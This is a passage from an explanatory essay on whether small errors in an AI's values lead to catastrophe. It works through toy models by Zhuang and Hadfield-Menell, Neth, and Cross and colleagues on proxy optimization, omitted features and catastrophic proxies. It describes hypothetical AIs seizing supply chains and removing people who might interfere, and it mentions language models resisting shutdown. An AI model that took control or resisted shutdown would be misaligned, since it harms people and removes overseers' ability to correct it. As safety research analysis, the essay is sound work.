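| Nothing | 89% | 0% |

Yudkowsky's examples belong in the bottom row. Even if scores multiply, people lose only 8 percent when an AI devotes half as much to variety as to each of the other parts.

Human values probably don't all multiply together or all add up. Consciousness seems to multiply, since a pleasure that nobody feels is hardly a pleasure. Boredom is less clear, because someone who values one perfect evening may think a billion copies of it are worth quite a lot, though far less than a billion different evenings. Even where values add, losing one isn't necessarily safe, because it may have been most of the total.

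### What counts as slight

The gap between the bottom row and the others relates closely to an objection that the researcher Katja Grace raised in her 2019 post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She doubted that even the smallest difference between an AI's values and good ones would mean losing everything. She wrote that the usual examples leave out some value entirely and assume that the AI takes over the world quickly and keeps its values forever.

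Grace guessed that an AI that learned its values from data would make milder mistakes. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention the nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect idea of a face would usually still be very facelike. She returned to this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that small differences in utility functions, which assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is, may not be catastrophic. Programs trained on photographs generate convincing human faces, almost always with noses. She saw forgetting boredom as the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory.

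This is a good reason to stop treating Yudkowsky's omissions as typical errors, but a weaker reason to expect good results from an AI that optimizes hard, because a program that generates faces is designed to produce typical ones. When researchers instead search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. A reader of Grace's 2019 post proposed testing whether the image a network rates as most catlike looks like a cat to us. Another reader thought such networks fail because they learn only from still photographs, and that a system that could also touch things and see what happened would learn concepts much more like ours. That may be right about trees and cats, but it is harder to say what the equivalent training in human values would be, since people don't agree on what their values are.

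Grace also thought that people might get many chances to fix mistakes. If AI gradually becomes a large part of how the world works, a lot depends on whether people correct its errors faster than its influence grows. By the time AI makes most of the decisions, its values might be good enough that people would consider the future it creates a utopia, even if not the best they could have imagined. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* similarly compared giving an AI values to writing down a 12-digit phone number. Someone who hears the whole number once before writing it down will probably get it wrong. It is much safer to write each digit as it comes, with a chance to ask for corrections. On this view, the fragility comes from trying to specify everything in advance.

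These replies concern Control and the likely size of the error. They don't settle what happens if an AI with a small error ends up deciding everything.

### Small by one measure and large by another

Some people who discussed Grace's post thought both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. Fragility is how much the worth of the outcome changes when we change the goals a little and leave everything else alone. That depends on which change we make and on what "everything else" includes. For example, an AI that chooses at random from the best tenth of its plans may do much less harm with a flawed goal than an AI that insists on the very best plan.

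"A little" is also ambiguous, because there are many ways to measure the distance between two goals. The toy model in *On the fragility of values* has a hundred valuable things, such as friendship, love and autonomy, each with a score. The right utility function, *U*, is the lowest of the hundred scores, so a future is only as good as its worst feature. If the designers forget autonomy, their function, *V*, is the lowest of the other 99 scores.

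The definitions of *V* and *U* are very close, because 99 of the 100 items are the same. But an AI that maximizes *V* has no reason to raise autonomy above zero. In the future it makes, *V* is as high as possible and *U* is probably zero. The two functions are therefore far apart in how they rate the same future.

A change can also be large in the definition but small in its effects. Suppose the designers get *U* right but accidentally add a bonus, *W*, which is always between 0 and 1. The rules for *W* might run to a thousand pages about teaspoon design. The AI now maximizes *U* + *W*. If the best possible future has a *U* of 80, the AI can get a total of at least 80 by choosing that future. Any future it chooses must therefore have a total of at least 80, and *W* contributes at most 1, so *U* is at least 79.

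The post concludes that values are fragile when people write them down but fairly robust once they are utility functions. This is true if "close" means that two functions give nearly the same number to every possible future. But engineers can check an AI's goal only in the situations they think to test, not against every possible future, and a goal that looks almost perfect in those situations may still be a *V*.

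The model's rule for combining values also seems harsher than most people's values. A commenter imagined an AI that could make 999 good things a thousand times better, but only by making one other good thing 0.001 percent worse. If that one is already the lowest, the trade is unacceptable under the rule. So the model shows that omitting one item can be disastrous, but not that human values work this way.

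Even with an agreed measure of distance, some directions can matter more than others. Let *x* and *y* measure two ways a future can differ from the best one, and let its worth be 100 − 100*x*² − *y*². An AI whose favourite future is off by 1 unit in *x* produces a future worth 0, while an AI whose favourite is off by 1 unit in *y* produces one worth 99. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that some single blows would destroy all value and others would not, but it also means that the size of an error alone doesn't determine how much harm it does.

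An AI might also measure similarity differently from people. A person would say that a contented patient and a sedated one are in very different states, but an AI that tracks pain and little else might treat them as nearly the same. Defenders of Fragility can use this to explain how an error that is small by the AI's measure could be enormous by ours, but they then have to show that an AI trained on human judgments would still treat such different states as similar.

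### Would one person's ideal future suit another?

People's values also differ slightly from one another, so if any slight difference ruins an optimized future, one person's ideal future should be nearly worthless to another. Carlsmith makes this point using what he calls extremal Goodhart, the closest thing to a general argument for value fragility that he has seen. Two slightly different utility functions may agree on familiar outcomes but not at all across the far larger range that hard optimization searches. If so, we can't use the fact that an outcome scores highest on one function to predict its score on the other. We should expect that outcome to be about as worthless by the second function as a random arrangement of matter.

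Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, since someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. But it isn't specific to machines. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience endlessly, or to live blissfully inside an experience machine. Yudkowsky thinks such values would ruin the future, so if the friends still hold them after careful thought, they are in effect paperclip maximizers from his point of view.

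Small disagreements between people can also lead to very different ideals. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both groups are human and think in similar ways, but Carlsmith points out that, at the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians may prefer an empty one. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. From Balboa Park to West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes, because they all follow the same route. After that, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

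One response is to accept the conclusion, which implies that almost everybody's ideal future is nearly worthless to almost everybody else. Carlsmith points out that even one's own later self would then be a threat, because reading a book or falling in love might change one's values a little. Only one's present self would be safe to put in charge of the universe. He doesn't hold this view, and he thinks plenty of people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips. Accepting the conclusion would also weaken the case against AI in particular, since handing the future to a machine with nearly right values would be no worse than handing it to a well-meaning neighbour.

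Another response is to deny that value is fragile to differences as small as those between people's values. Everyday life seems to support this, since most of what other people do in pursuit of their own goals doesn't make the rest of us worse off by our own standards, and much of it helps. But these people have ordinary amounts of power, so they have to trade and compromise. Nobody has yet had the power to reshape the universe to suit themselves, so we haven't seen the case that extremal Goodhart is about.

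If the denial is right, some error in an AI's values is tolerable. An AI whose values were as close to ours as our neighbours' are would be good enough, at least if the differences were of a similar kind. Carlsmith suggests that any reason why extremal Goodhart fails between people would be a clue to where it fails for AI. Perhaps many human desires saturate. Once someone has a comfortable home and a happy family, more resources don't help much, and they can afford to be generous with the rest. He then asks whether designers could give an AI values that saturate too.

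### Agreeing after reflection

People who differ now might also agree later. Yudkowsky and Carlsmith's friends could think harder about experience machines and arrive at the same view. If so, the differences between people are temporary, and Fragility would not apply to them.

Carlsmith's later writing separates two claims that this response can blur, though either can be true without the other. Fragility is about what happens when someone optimizes hard for slightly different values. Failure to converge means that people who start with slightly different desires and convictions may end up with different values, however carefully they reflect.

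Suppose one sister cares a little more about adventure and the other a little more about comfort. This is a serious problem only if they would still have different values after reflection and even that small difference leads to futures that one of them finds worthless. If reflection would bring them to exactly the same values, they would have no conflict, even if value were extremely fragile. If they would never agree, but each would find the other's ideal future almost as good as her own, then value isn't fragile over a difference the size of theirs.

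Carlsmith calls convergence among people a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but he notes that pessimists about AI describe reflection in terms that also fit people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of conflicting tendencies, and that their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Most of us could say the same about ourselves. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects false beliefs, because predictions based on them fail, but doesn't correct goals in the same way. He also says that many different sets of goals are stable under reflection. If this is true of AI, we need a further reason to think it isn't true of people.

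Whether convergence among people would help with AI depends on why people converge. If they converge because they share a biology, an AI that lacks this biology may reflect for a million years and still reach different values. If they converge because there are good reasons for the values they reach, and those reasons would motivate any agent that understood them, then a nearly right AI should reach the same values, and Persistence fails.

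## An objective that leaves out some of what matters

Yudkowsky's AI without boredom ruins the future because its goal leaves out one thing that people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more general argument about omissions in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a response to Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI*. Russell pointed out that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

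Suppose an AI is asked to design a car that is as fast and as cheap as possible, and nobody mentions safety. It removes the airbags and seat belts and thins the doors because each change makes the car a little faster or cheaper, not because it has anything against safety. The colour of the seats is also missing from the objective, but it affects neither speed nor price, so the AI has no reason to push it to an extreme. This is one reason Russell says only that an optimizer will "often" set the omitted variables to extreme values.

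Yudkowsky and Soares still quote the remark in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to support the broader claim that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. This is clearest when returns never diminish. If an acre of wheat always earns slightly more than an acre of barley, the most profitable farm grows only wheat. If returns diminish, the most profitable farm may well grow some of each.

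### A budget that everything shares

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model in which something close to Russell's remark is a theorem. A state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, or features, each measuring something people want more of. The model has four other parts:

- True value depends on all *n* features, and it rises whenever one of them rises and the others stay the same.
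- The proxy depends on only *k* of the features, with *k* less than *n*, and rises with each of those.
- Every feature costs something, and a state is affordable only if its total cost stays within a fixed budget.
- Each feature has a lower bound, which is the least of it there can be.

The AI starts from a feasible state and moves gradually through others until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing more about the path it takes.

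The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers choose a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement quality.

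Suppose the site starts with 2 units each of revenue and quality and 6 units each of diversity and well-being, and no feature can fall below zero. The table shows one route the AI might take.

| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Spare budget used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
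| Later | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and true value rise together, and even the first cuts to diversity and well-being are worth making. Then the proxy keeps rising while true value falls below where it started. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their example, true value rose, levelled off and then dropped quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two features they put in the proxy.

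### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the AI has settled on a state with the highest possible proxy score, but one omitted feature, say diversity, is still above its lower bound. The AI could reduce diversity slightly without changing the score, because the proxy doesn't depend on diversity. That would free some of the budget, which the AI could use to increase revenue slightly and raise the score. But then the original state didn't have the highest possible score. So if the AI settles on a state with the highest possible score, every omitted feature must be at its lower bound.

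The argument works for any number of features and savings of any size, because even a saving of one cent buys something the proxy counts.

The model assumes that every feature competes for the same resources, but real features may support each other. Users who enjoy a community come back and see more advertisements, so keeping them happy can increase revenue even if revenue is the site's only goal. The model rules this out because it assumes that cutting well-being always frees resources and never reduces revenue. How long such support lasts depends on whether the AI finds a substitute that takes fewer resources, as with the AI that lets people keep their friends because friends make them happy.

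The proof also assumes that having more always improves the score on the proxy. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions Russell's remark on this point. It describes an AI that makes widgets and can choose among five policies. The conventional method makes 10 widgets, an efficient one 15 and an innovative one 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the universe yields 10<sup>60</sup>. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible would choose to take over the universe, while one whose goal is to make exactly 15 seems to have no reason to do anything alarming.

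The post then argues that even the modest goal can be dangerous in an unpredictable world. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15, so that its score is −(*v* − 15)<sup>2</sup> when it makes *v* widgets. Its expected score is then

−(variance of *v*) − (average of *v* − 15)<sup>2</sup>.

An ordinary factory that averages 15 widgets with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the AI seizes the factory's supply chain, builds a lot of spare capacity and removes anyone who might interfere, it might reduce the variance to 0.01 and score −0.01. So the AI still has an incentive to take control, because steadier production scores higher.

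However, this incentive is much weaker than the widget maximizer's, because control can gain this AI at most 4 points, while the maximizer's possible gain has no such limit. A small penalty for seizing things, or a small risk of ending up with no factory, could outweigh that gain of 4 points.

### Happiness without beauty

Even when omitted features do fall to their minimum, people may not be worse off, as the philosopher Sven Neth shows with a smaller example. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, imagines a world with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget is

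2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice the resources of the one before, so concentrating on one feature is wasteful. The best plan spends 10 on each, which makes *x* and *y* both about 3.32 and true value about 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy includes only happiness. The AI reduces beauty to zero, which still uses 1 unit of resources because 2<sup>0</sup> = 1, and puts the other 19 into happiness. It ends with happiness near 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a true value of about 4.25.

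If the world started at (3, 3), which is worth 6, people end up worse off. The first step helped them, because the starting point used only 16 of the 20 units of resources and the AI could put the remaining 4 into happiness without reducing beauty. That takes the world to (3.58, 3), worth 6.58. Each trade of beauty for happiness after that is worse than the last. When the AI gives up the last unit of beauty, happiness rises by only about 0.08, from 4.17 to 4.25.

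If the world started at (2, 2), it was worth 4, and the same AI with the same flawed goal has made it slightly better. All the beauty is gone, but there was so little of either feature at the start that the gain in happiness outweighs the loss.

### When does optimization make things worse?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell knew that driving omitted features to their minimum need not be harmful. They therefore looked for a condition that would guarantee harm, and chose one that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a compact set, meaning a set that includes its own edges and doesn't go on forever in any direction. Roughly, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or bad. The condition doesn't take the features' lower bounds into account.

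Compactness holds in the example of happiness and beauty. No feasible state has more than about 4.32 units of happiness, so if beauty keeps falling, total value must eventually fall too. Compactness fails if true value is *x* + 2*y* and the constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5. Each unit of *x* that the AI gives up then allows another unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much. The state (−96, 50) is feasible and worth 4, and one could continue in that direction forever. A proxy that counts only *y* does no harm here, since people would also want to put everything into *y*.

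Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete proxy can do unlimited damage exactly when Compactness holds. In that case, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true value down to any given level or below, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. The proof reuses the earlier argument. Among all feasible states with a true value of at least −1,000, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the AI can cut an omitted feature a bit further and get an even higher score. So the states with the highest scores overall must have a true value below −1,000.

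Neth objects that the result depends mostly on the proviso about how far a feature can fall. In his example, Compactness holds whether the world starts at (3, 3) or (2, 2), but the AI leaves people worse off in the first case and better off in the second. In this respect Compactness is too weak. If beauty could fall to −10, the AI would end near (4.32, −10), worth about −5.7, even though lowering beauty from zero to −10 would add only 0.07 units of happiness. A lower bound of zero rules out a loss this large.

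Neth also thinks Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any true value with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state could be worse than −100, then every feasible state would be worth at least −100. The feasible states include ones with less and less of everything, without end, so they don't form a compact set. But an incomplete proxy can do harm even when there is such a limit. Neth shows this by rescaling *x* + *y* to lie between 0 and 1 while ranking states in the same order. People still want the balanced state, and the AI still goes to the corner.

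Neth proposes two replacements. **Minimal Balance** requires every feasible state with the highest true value to have at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Since the AI ends with all the omitted features at their minimum, it can't end in a best state. Neth supports this condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed pot of money. The proxy represents only some of them, and a good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing.

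**Actual Balance** requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present state. It follows that the AI eventually makes things worse than they are now. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes the number of papers it publishes. Publishing many more papers might be worth a small loss of significance per paper. But if the papers had no significance at all, no number of them would make the department's research as good as it is today.

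| | Starting at (3, 3) | Starting at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Holds | Fails |
| Result of optimizing happiness alone | Loss of 1.75 | Gain of 0.25 |

Actual Balance gets both cases right, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the AI will remove a feature completely, and that no world achievable with the available resources would be as good as this one if it lacked that feature, very little is left to prove. Its main use is to identify the point of disagreement, which is whether anything else could replace the features an AI's goal leaves out.

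Neth concedes that his results are about the long run. They don't establish how soon the decline begins, or whether true value rises first. He finds it "foolish to hope that we're all dead before we see proxy failure", but an AI that stops optimizing early may never reach the harmful stage. The near-miss argument needs the premise Hard optimization to exclude this possibility.

The model also covers only some kinds of proxy, mainly those that leave features out. Neth extends the result about omitted features to a proxy that measures something merely correlated with what people care about. Proxies that include every feature but weigh them wrongly need a different treatment, which *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) provides. The basic model also leaves out uncertainty and other agents. Neth notes that outside forces might keep an omitted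 feature above its minimum if the AI doesn't fully control the world, though he wouldn't rely on this.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Designers of real systems often revise an objective when they dislike the results, so a proxy that never changes may be an unfair test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider what happens if people can intervene at regular intervals to change the proxy or turn the AI off.

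Without further assumptions, this doesn't help much. The AI might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to turn it off immediately. They therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it never reduces an omitted feature more than it has to in order to raise the proxy. They also assume that it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

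The right proxy depends on the current state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra value people would get from devoting slightly more resources to it. If the proxy consists of the features with the highest sensitivities, people benefit when a small amount of resources moves from other features to those. After a while the sensitivities change, and people choose a new proxy.

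For example, suppose happiness is at 4 and beauty at 1. Raising happiness further would take a lot of the budget, so another unit of budget does more good if it goes to beauty. With beauty as the proxy, the AI moves the world towards the best state. If people stop it when the two features are equal, they get the full 6.64, although the AI's goal never included happiness.

Another remedy is to prevent the AI from affecting omitted features. In the world that starts at (2, 2), an AI that had to leave beauty at 2 could raise happiness to 4, for a total of 6. If it were free to sacrifice beauty, the total would be only 4.25.

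Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges on the best possible state if people can use both remedies together and returns diminish suitably. In each round, the proxy consists of the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays fixed. The recommendation site reaches its best state in four rounds, with at most two of its features in each proxy.

| Round | Features in the proxy | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
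|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 16.00 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Quality, well-being | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, quality | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.00 |

When the proxy was permanently set to revenue and quality, the same site ended at 14.1. So a goal can always leave out half of what matters without doing any harm, if people keep changing which half it leaves out.

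Neth doubts that the designers could do this in practice. Rounds 2 and 4 include well-being in the proxy, but the designers originally left it out because they couldn't measure it. To choose the features for each round, they also have to know how much every feature contributes to true value in the current state. To hold the other features fixed, they have to detect changes in them. Designers who could do this would have little need for a proxy. The result also relies on Compactness, which Neth has already criticized.

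He suggests a less demanding version that he calls chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimize it, stop it when life seems to be getting worse, and try to build a better one. They only need to notice whether things are improving overall, without measuring every feature. Things might get worse from the start, so this doesn't guarantee an improvement, let alone the best state, but it would keep the AI from continuing towards the corner.

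Even telling whether the AI is making life better or worse overall can be difficult. The damage may appear years later, or a drought or a hostile government may make life worse while the AI is helping. The AI must also allow people to turn it off. Neth cites some evidence of current language models resisting shutdown, though he thinks it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every state. Chill optimization doesn't challenge the near-miss argument's Fragility premise, but tries to make the Hard optimization and Control premises false.

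### Is an omission a small error?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives good support to one step in the case for Fragility, that omitting a value from the objective leads to a future with as little of that value as possible. Yudkowsky reached this conclusion by imagining particular futures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove it for any incomplete proxy that can always use more resources, as long as the features compete for them.

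It gives much less support to the claim that such a future is worth very little. In the world of happiness and beauty, the AI ignores half of what people value and still achieves 64 percent of the best possible total. With a hundred features instead of four, and the same kind of budget as the recommendation site, leaving out one feature reduces the best possible total from 100 to 99.5, a loss people might not notice.

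Losses can be far greater if the omitted feature can fall well below zero. Neglecting friendship can at worst leave a person with no friends, but pain can keep getting worse. An AI that neglects pain may therefore do damage without the limit that applies to one that neglects friendship, so the number of features on the list is a poor guide to the danger.

The result also depends on the size of the budget, which the model keeps fixed. A superintelligence would presumably invent better technology and so could produce more of everything. If the budget for happiness and beauty grows from 20 to 2,000, the AI that ignores beauty ends near (10.97, 0). Its total of 10.97 is only 55 percent of the new maximum, but far above the 6 that people had at (3, 3). Actual Balance no longer holds, because the AI can now produce enough happiness to compensate for the loss of beauty.

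If true value is instead *x* times *y*, a larger budget doesn't help, because true value falls from 9 to zero however much happiness the AI produces. So whether the values add or multiply matters even more for a superintelligence than for a system with today's resources.

Neth's conditions don't determine how large the loss is, because they depend only on how people rank states. On his squeezed scale from 0 to 1, the best state is worth about 0.999 and the AI's state about 0.986. The states are in the same order as before, and optimization still makes things worse than at (3, 3), but the loss is now about 1 percent of the best possible value. Actual Balance can therefore hold when Fragility is false.

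Leaving a value out entirely is also a larger error than giving it the wrong weight. A goal that gave beauty half its proper weight would lead to a state worth 97 percent as much as the best one. So Katja Grace's doubt that a trained AI would forget a value entirely applies here too.

Designers can also knowingly leave out something that matters, as the designers of the recommendation site did with well-being because they couldn't measure it. An AI trained on people's judgments may have the same gap if the people judging its work can't see some of its effects. More training examples might not help, because every example could omit the same thing.

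## A goal that matches ours in almost every state of the world

An AI's goal can include everything people value and still be dangerous if it rates almost every situation as people would but wildly overrates one. Cross and colleagues study this kind of error mathematically. In their model, researchers train a powerful agent, check that its goal is close enough to human values, and release it to optimize the world. Nobody corrects the agent afterwards, so people are safe only if the check rules out every disastrous goal.

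In the model, *f* is the value people assign to each state of the world, and *g* is the value the agent assigns to it. The check limits how much *g* may differ from *f*, and any *g* that passes counts as a proxy for *f*.

### Optimizing power

The agent starts with a probability for every state of the world and moves probability towards the states it rates highly. A number *k*, its optimizing power, determines how far it goes. Cross and colleagues call such a process an optimizer if it meets these conditions:

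- At zero power, the starting probabilities stay as they are.
- More power never lowers the expected value of *g*.
- As power grows without limit, the probability of ending up in a state that *g* rates close to its maximum approaches 1.

The paper's full definition also requires the expected value of *g* to approach its maximum. This follows automatically when values have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all of its results.

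A proxy is catastrophic if every optimizer, whatever its starting probabilities, brings the expected value of *f* to its minimum as power grows without limit. In a graded version of this definition, a proxy is η-catastrophic if the expected value of *f* always ends up at or below some number η that is less than the best value available.

This definition is strict in that it excludes a proxy that leads some optimizers to disaster and others to a good outcome. But it doesn't require the outcome to be very bad, because the minimum of *f* is only the worst state in the model. If the worst thing that could happen on a railway were a ten-minute delay, a proxy that guaranteed the delay would be "catastrophic".

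In the paper's own, more dangerous railway example, two trains are approaching a junction, and an agent controls two switches that determine whether each train goes straight or turns. People want both trains to go straight. If only one turns, that wastes time, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's goal matches people's in every case except the crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
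|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One example of an optimizer is the Boltzmann optimizer. It multiplies the starting probability *p*(*x*) of each state by *e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup> and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of *x* = *p*(*x*)*e*<sup>*kg*(*x*)</sup> ÷ (sum of *p*(*y*)*e*<sup>*kg*(*y*)</sup> over all states *y*)

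Suppose the four settings are equally likely at the start. The next table shows what happens as power increases.

| Optimizing power | Chance that both go straight | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 32% | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 26% | 70% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.006 |

At low power, the agent mostly abandons the two slow settings, so the best and worst settings both become more likely. At higher power, the best setting also becomes less likely as the crash becomes more likely.

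### Wrong about one state

The first theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states, each valued from 0 (the worst imaginable outcome) to 1 (the best). A proxy passes the check if *f* and *g* differ on at most a fraction β of the states. The theorem assumes that people don't value all states equally and rate none at a perfect 1. Under these assumptions, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if the check allows *f* and *g* to differ on at least one state, meaning that β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

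The proof works like the railway table. It uses a goal that matches *f* everywhere except at the worst state, which is rated 1. An agent with this goal prefers the worst state to any other, and every optimizer eventually takes the agent there. With four settings, the researchers would have to get β below 1/4. Each additional switch doubles the number of settings, so with 20 switches β would have to be below about one in a million.

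People have more room for error if they consider some states perfect. Provided that *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists if and only if β is at least (*m* + 1) divided by the number of states, where *m* is the number of perfect ones. The agent can't rate anything above 1, so if it rates at least one perfect state at 1, some optimizer could choose that state. A catastrophic proxy therefore has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst.

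A proxy can fall outside the definition of catastrophic and still make people worse off, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. If people rated two straight tracks at 1, the railway agent would rank that setting and the crash equally. The proxy would no longer meet the definition, but a Boltzmann optimizer that started with equal probabilities would end up crashing the trains half the time.

Even one misrated state among a million can matter. Suppose a world has a million ordinary states, with values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the agent rates all of them correctly. The world also has one crash, which people rate 0 and the agent rates 1. A Boltzmann optimizer again starts by giving every state equal probability.

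| Optimizing power | Chance of the crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

As the agent's power rises from 0 to 50, people would see it getting better and better and would probably want to make it more powerful. This fits the fear of a runaway that comes without warning. The rarity of the crash state also gives little protection, because the agent's preference for the crash has an exponential effect. With a billion ordinary states instead of a million, the power at which the chance of a crash reaches 50% rises only from about 94 to about 158.

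### Wrong about a sliver of the world

Exact agreement on nearly every state is a strange requirement for a trained system, so the next model also allows small differences. Each state of the world is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both *f* and *g* are continuous, meaning they have no sudden jumps, and both reach 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. The researchers draw states from a distribution that spreads probability smoothly, so no single state has a positive probability. They guarantee that the probability that *f* and *g* differ by more than α is less than β.

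However small α and β are, as long as they are above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes. This is true for every possible *f*.

For example, suppose the world has one dimension, all states are equally likely to come up in the test, α is 0.1 and β is 0.01. We can build *g* by clipping *f* so that values below 0.05 become 0.05 and values above 0.95 become 0.95. This changes no value by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance. We then add a narrow spike that raises *g* to 1 at a state people rate 0, and a second spike elsewhere that lowers *g* to 0, because the model requires *g* to have a state worth 0. If each spike extends 0.002 to either side, the two cover 0.8 percent of the world, which is less than β, so the proxy passes. But the top of the upward spike is now the only state the agent rates 1, so unlimited optimization leads to a state that people consider the worst possible. The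 same construction works for a smaller β if the spikes are made narrower.

A spike like this looks contrived in one dimension but less so in many. A region that covers a tenth of the range in each of 20 dimensions takes up only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of the whole space. Twenty slightly unusual circumstances together might take an AI into a region that its testers never sampled.

Testing the worst state barely helps. If there is a single worst state and the researchers test the agent only there, no proxy can be fully catastrophic. But the proxy's spike can be right beside that state, where value is almost as low, so an η-catastrophic proxy still exists for any η above zero.

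A different check, requiring *g* to be within ε of *f* in every state, does rule out the worst proxies. People then lose at most 2ε, for much the same reason that the small bonus for teaspoon design did little harm. If ε is 0.05, the railway agent can't rate the crash above 0.05 or the straight tracks below 0.85.

Winter Cross, who proved the main theorems, doubts that anyone could enforce this check. The largest gap between *f* and *g* depends on every state, and changing *g* in one tiny region can alter it drastically. Cross suspects that any condition strong enough to be useful has the same problem. Even if *f* and *g* were known to change only gradually, so that testing a grid of states would be enough, the grid would be too large to test. A grid with ten points along each of 20 dimensions has 10<sup>20</sup> points, and the real world has far more dimensions.

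### The right values in the wrong proportions

In the paper's last model, value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and the agent cares about all of them. Both *f* and *g* are continuous and rise whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The agent can be wrong only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

Such an agent always ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. In any other state, it could still raise one attribute without lowering the rest. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. The frontier here includes points that real states approach without reaching. The worst loss therefore depends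 on the frontier point that people value least.

In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. Using better ingredients means serving fewer meals. At one extreme of this tradeoff, the kitchen makes as many meals as it can and nobody enjoys them. Some proxy goal ranks that outcome above all the other feasible ones, even though it always counts more satisfaction as better.

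This rarely amounts to a total catastrophe, since a restaurant that served hardly any meals and made its customers miserable would be even worse. The frontier can include the worst state of all only if every alternative is better than that state in some respect and worse in another. The paper describes this as possible but not very natural.

The theorem only weakly supports the near-miss argument, because it doesn't require the agent's trade-offs to be close to the right ones. Suppose the restaurant can score up to 10 each for meals and satisfaction, but the squares of the two scores can't add up to more than 100. People value the restaurant at roughly meals times satisfaction, but the agent maximizes a weighted sum of the two.

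| Weight on meals, relative to satisfaction | Meals | Satisfaction | Share of the best possible value |
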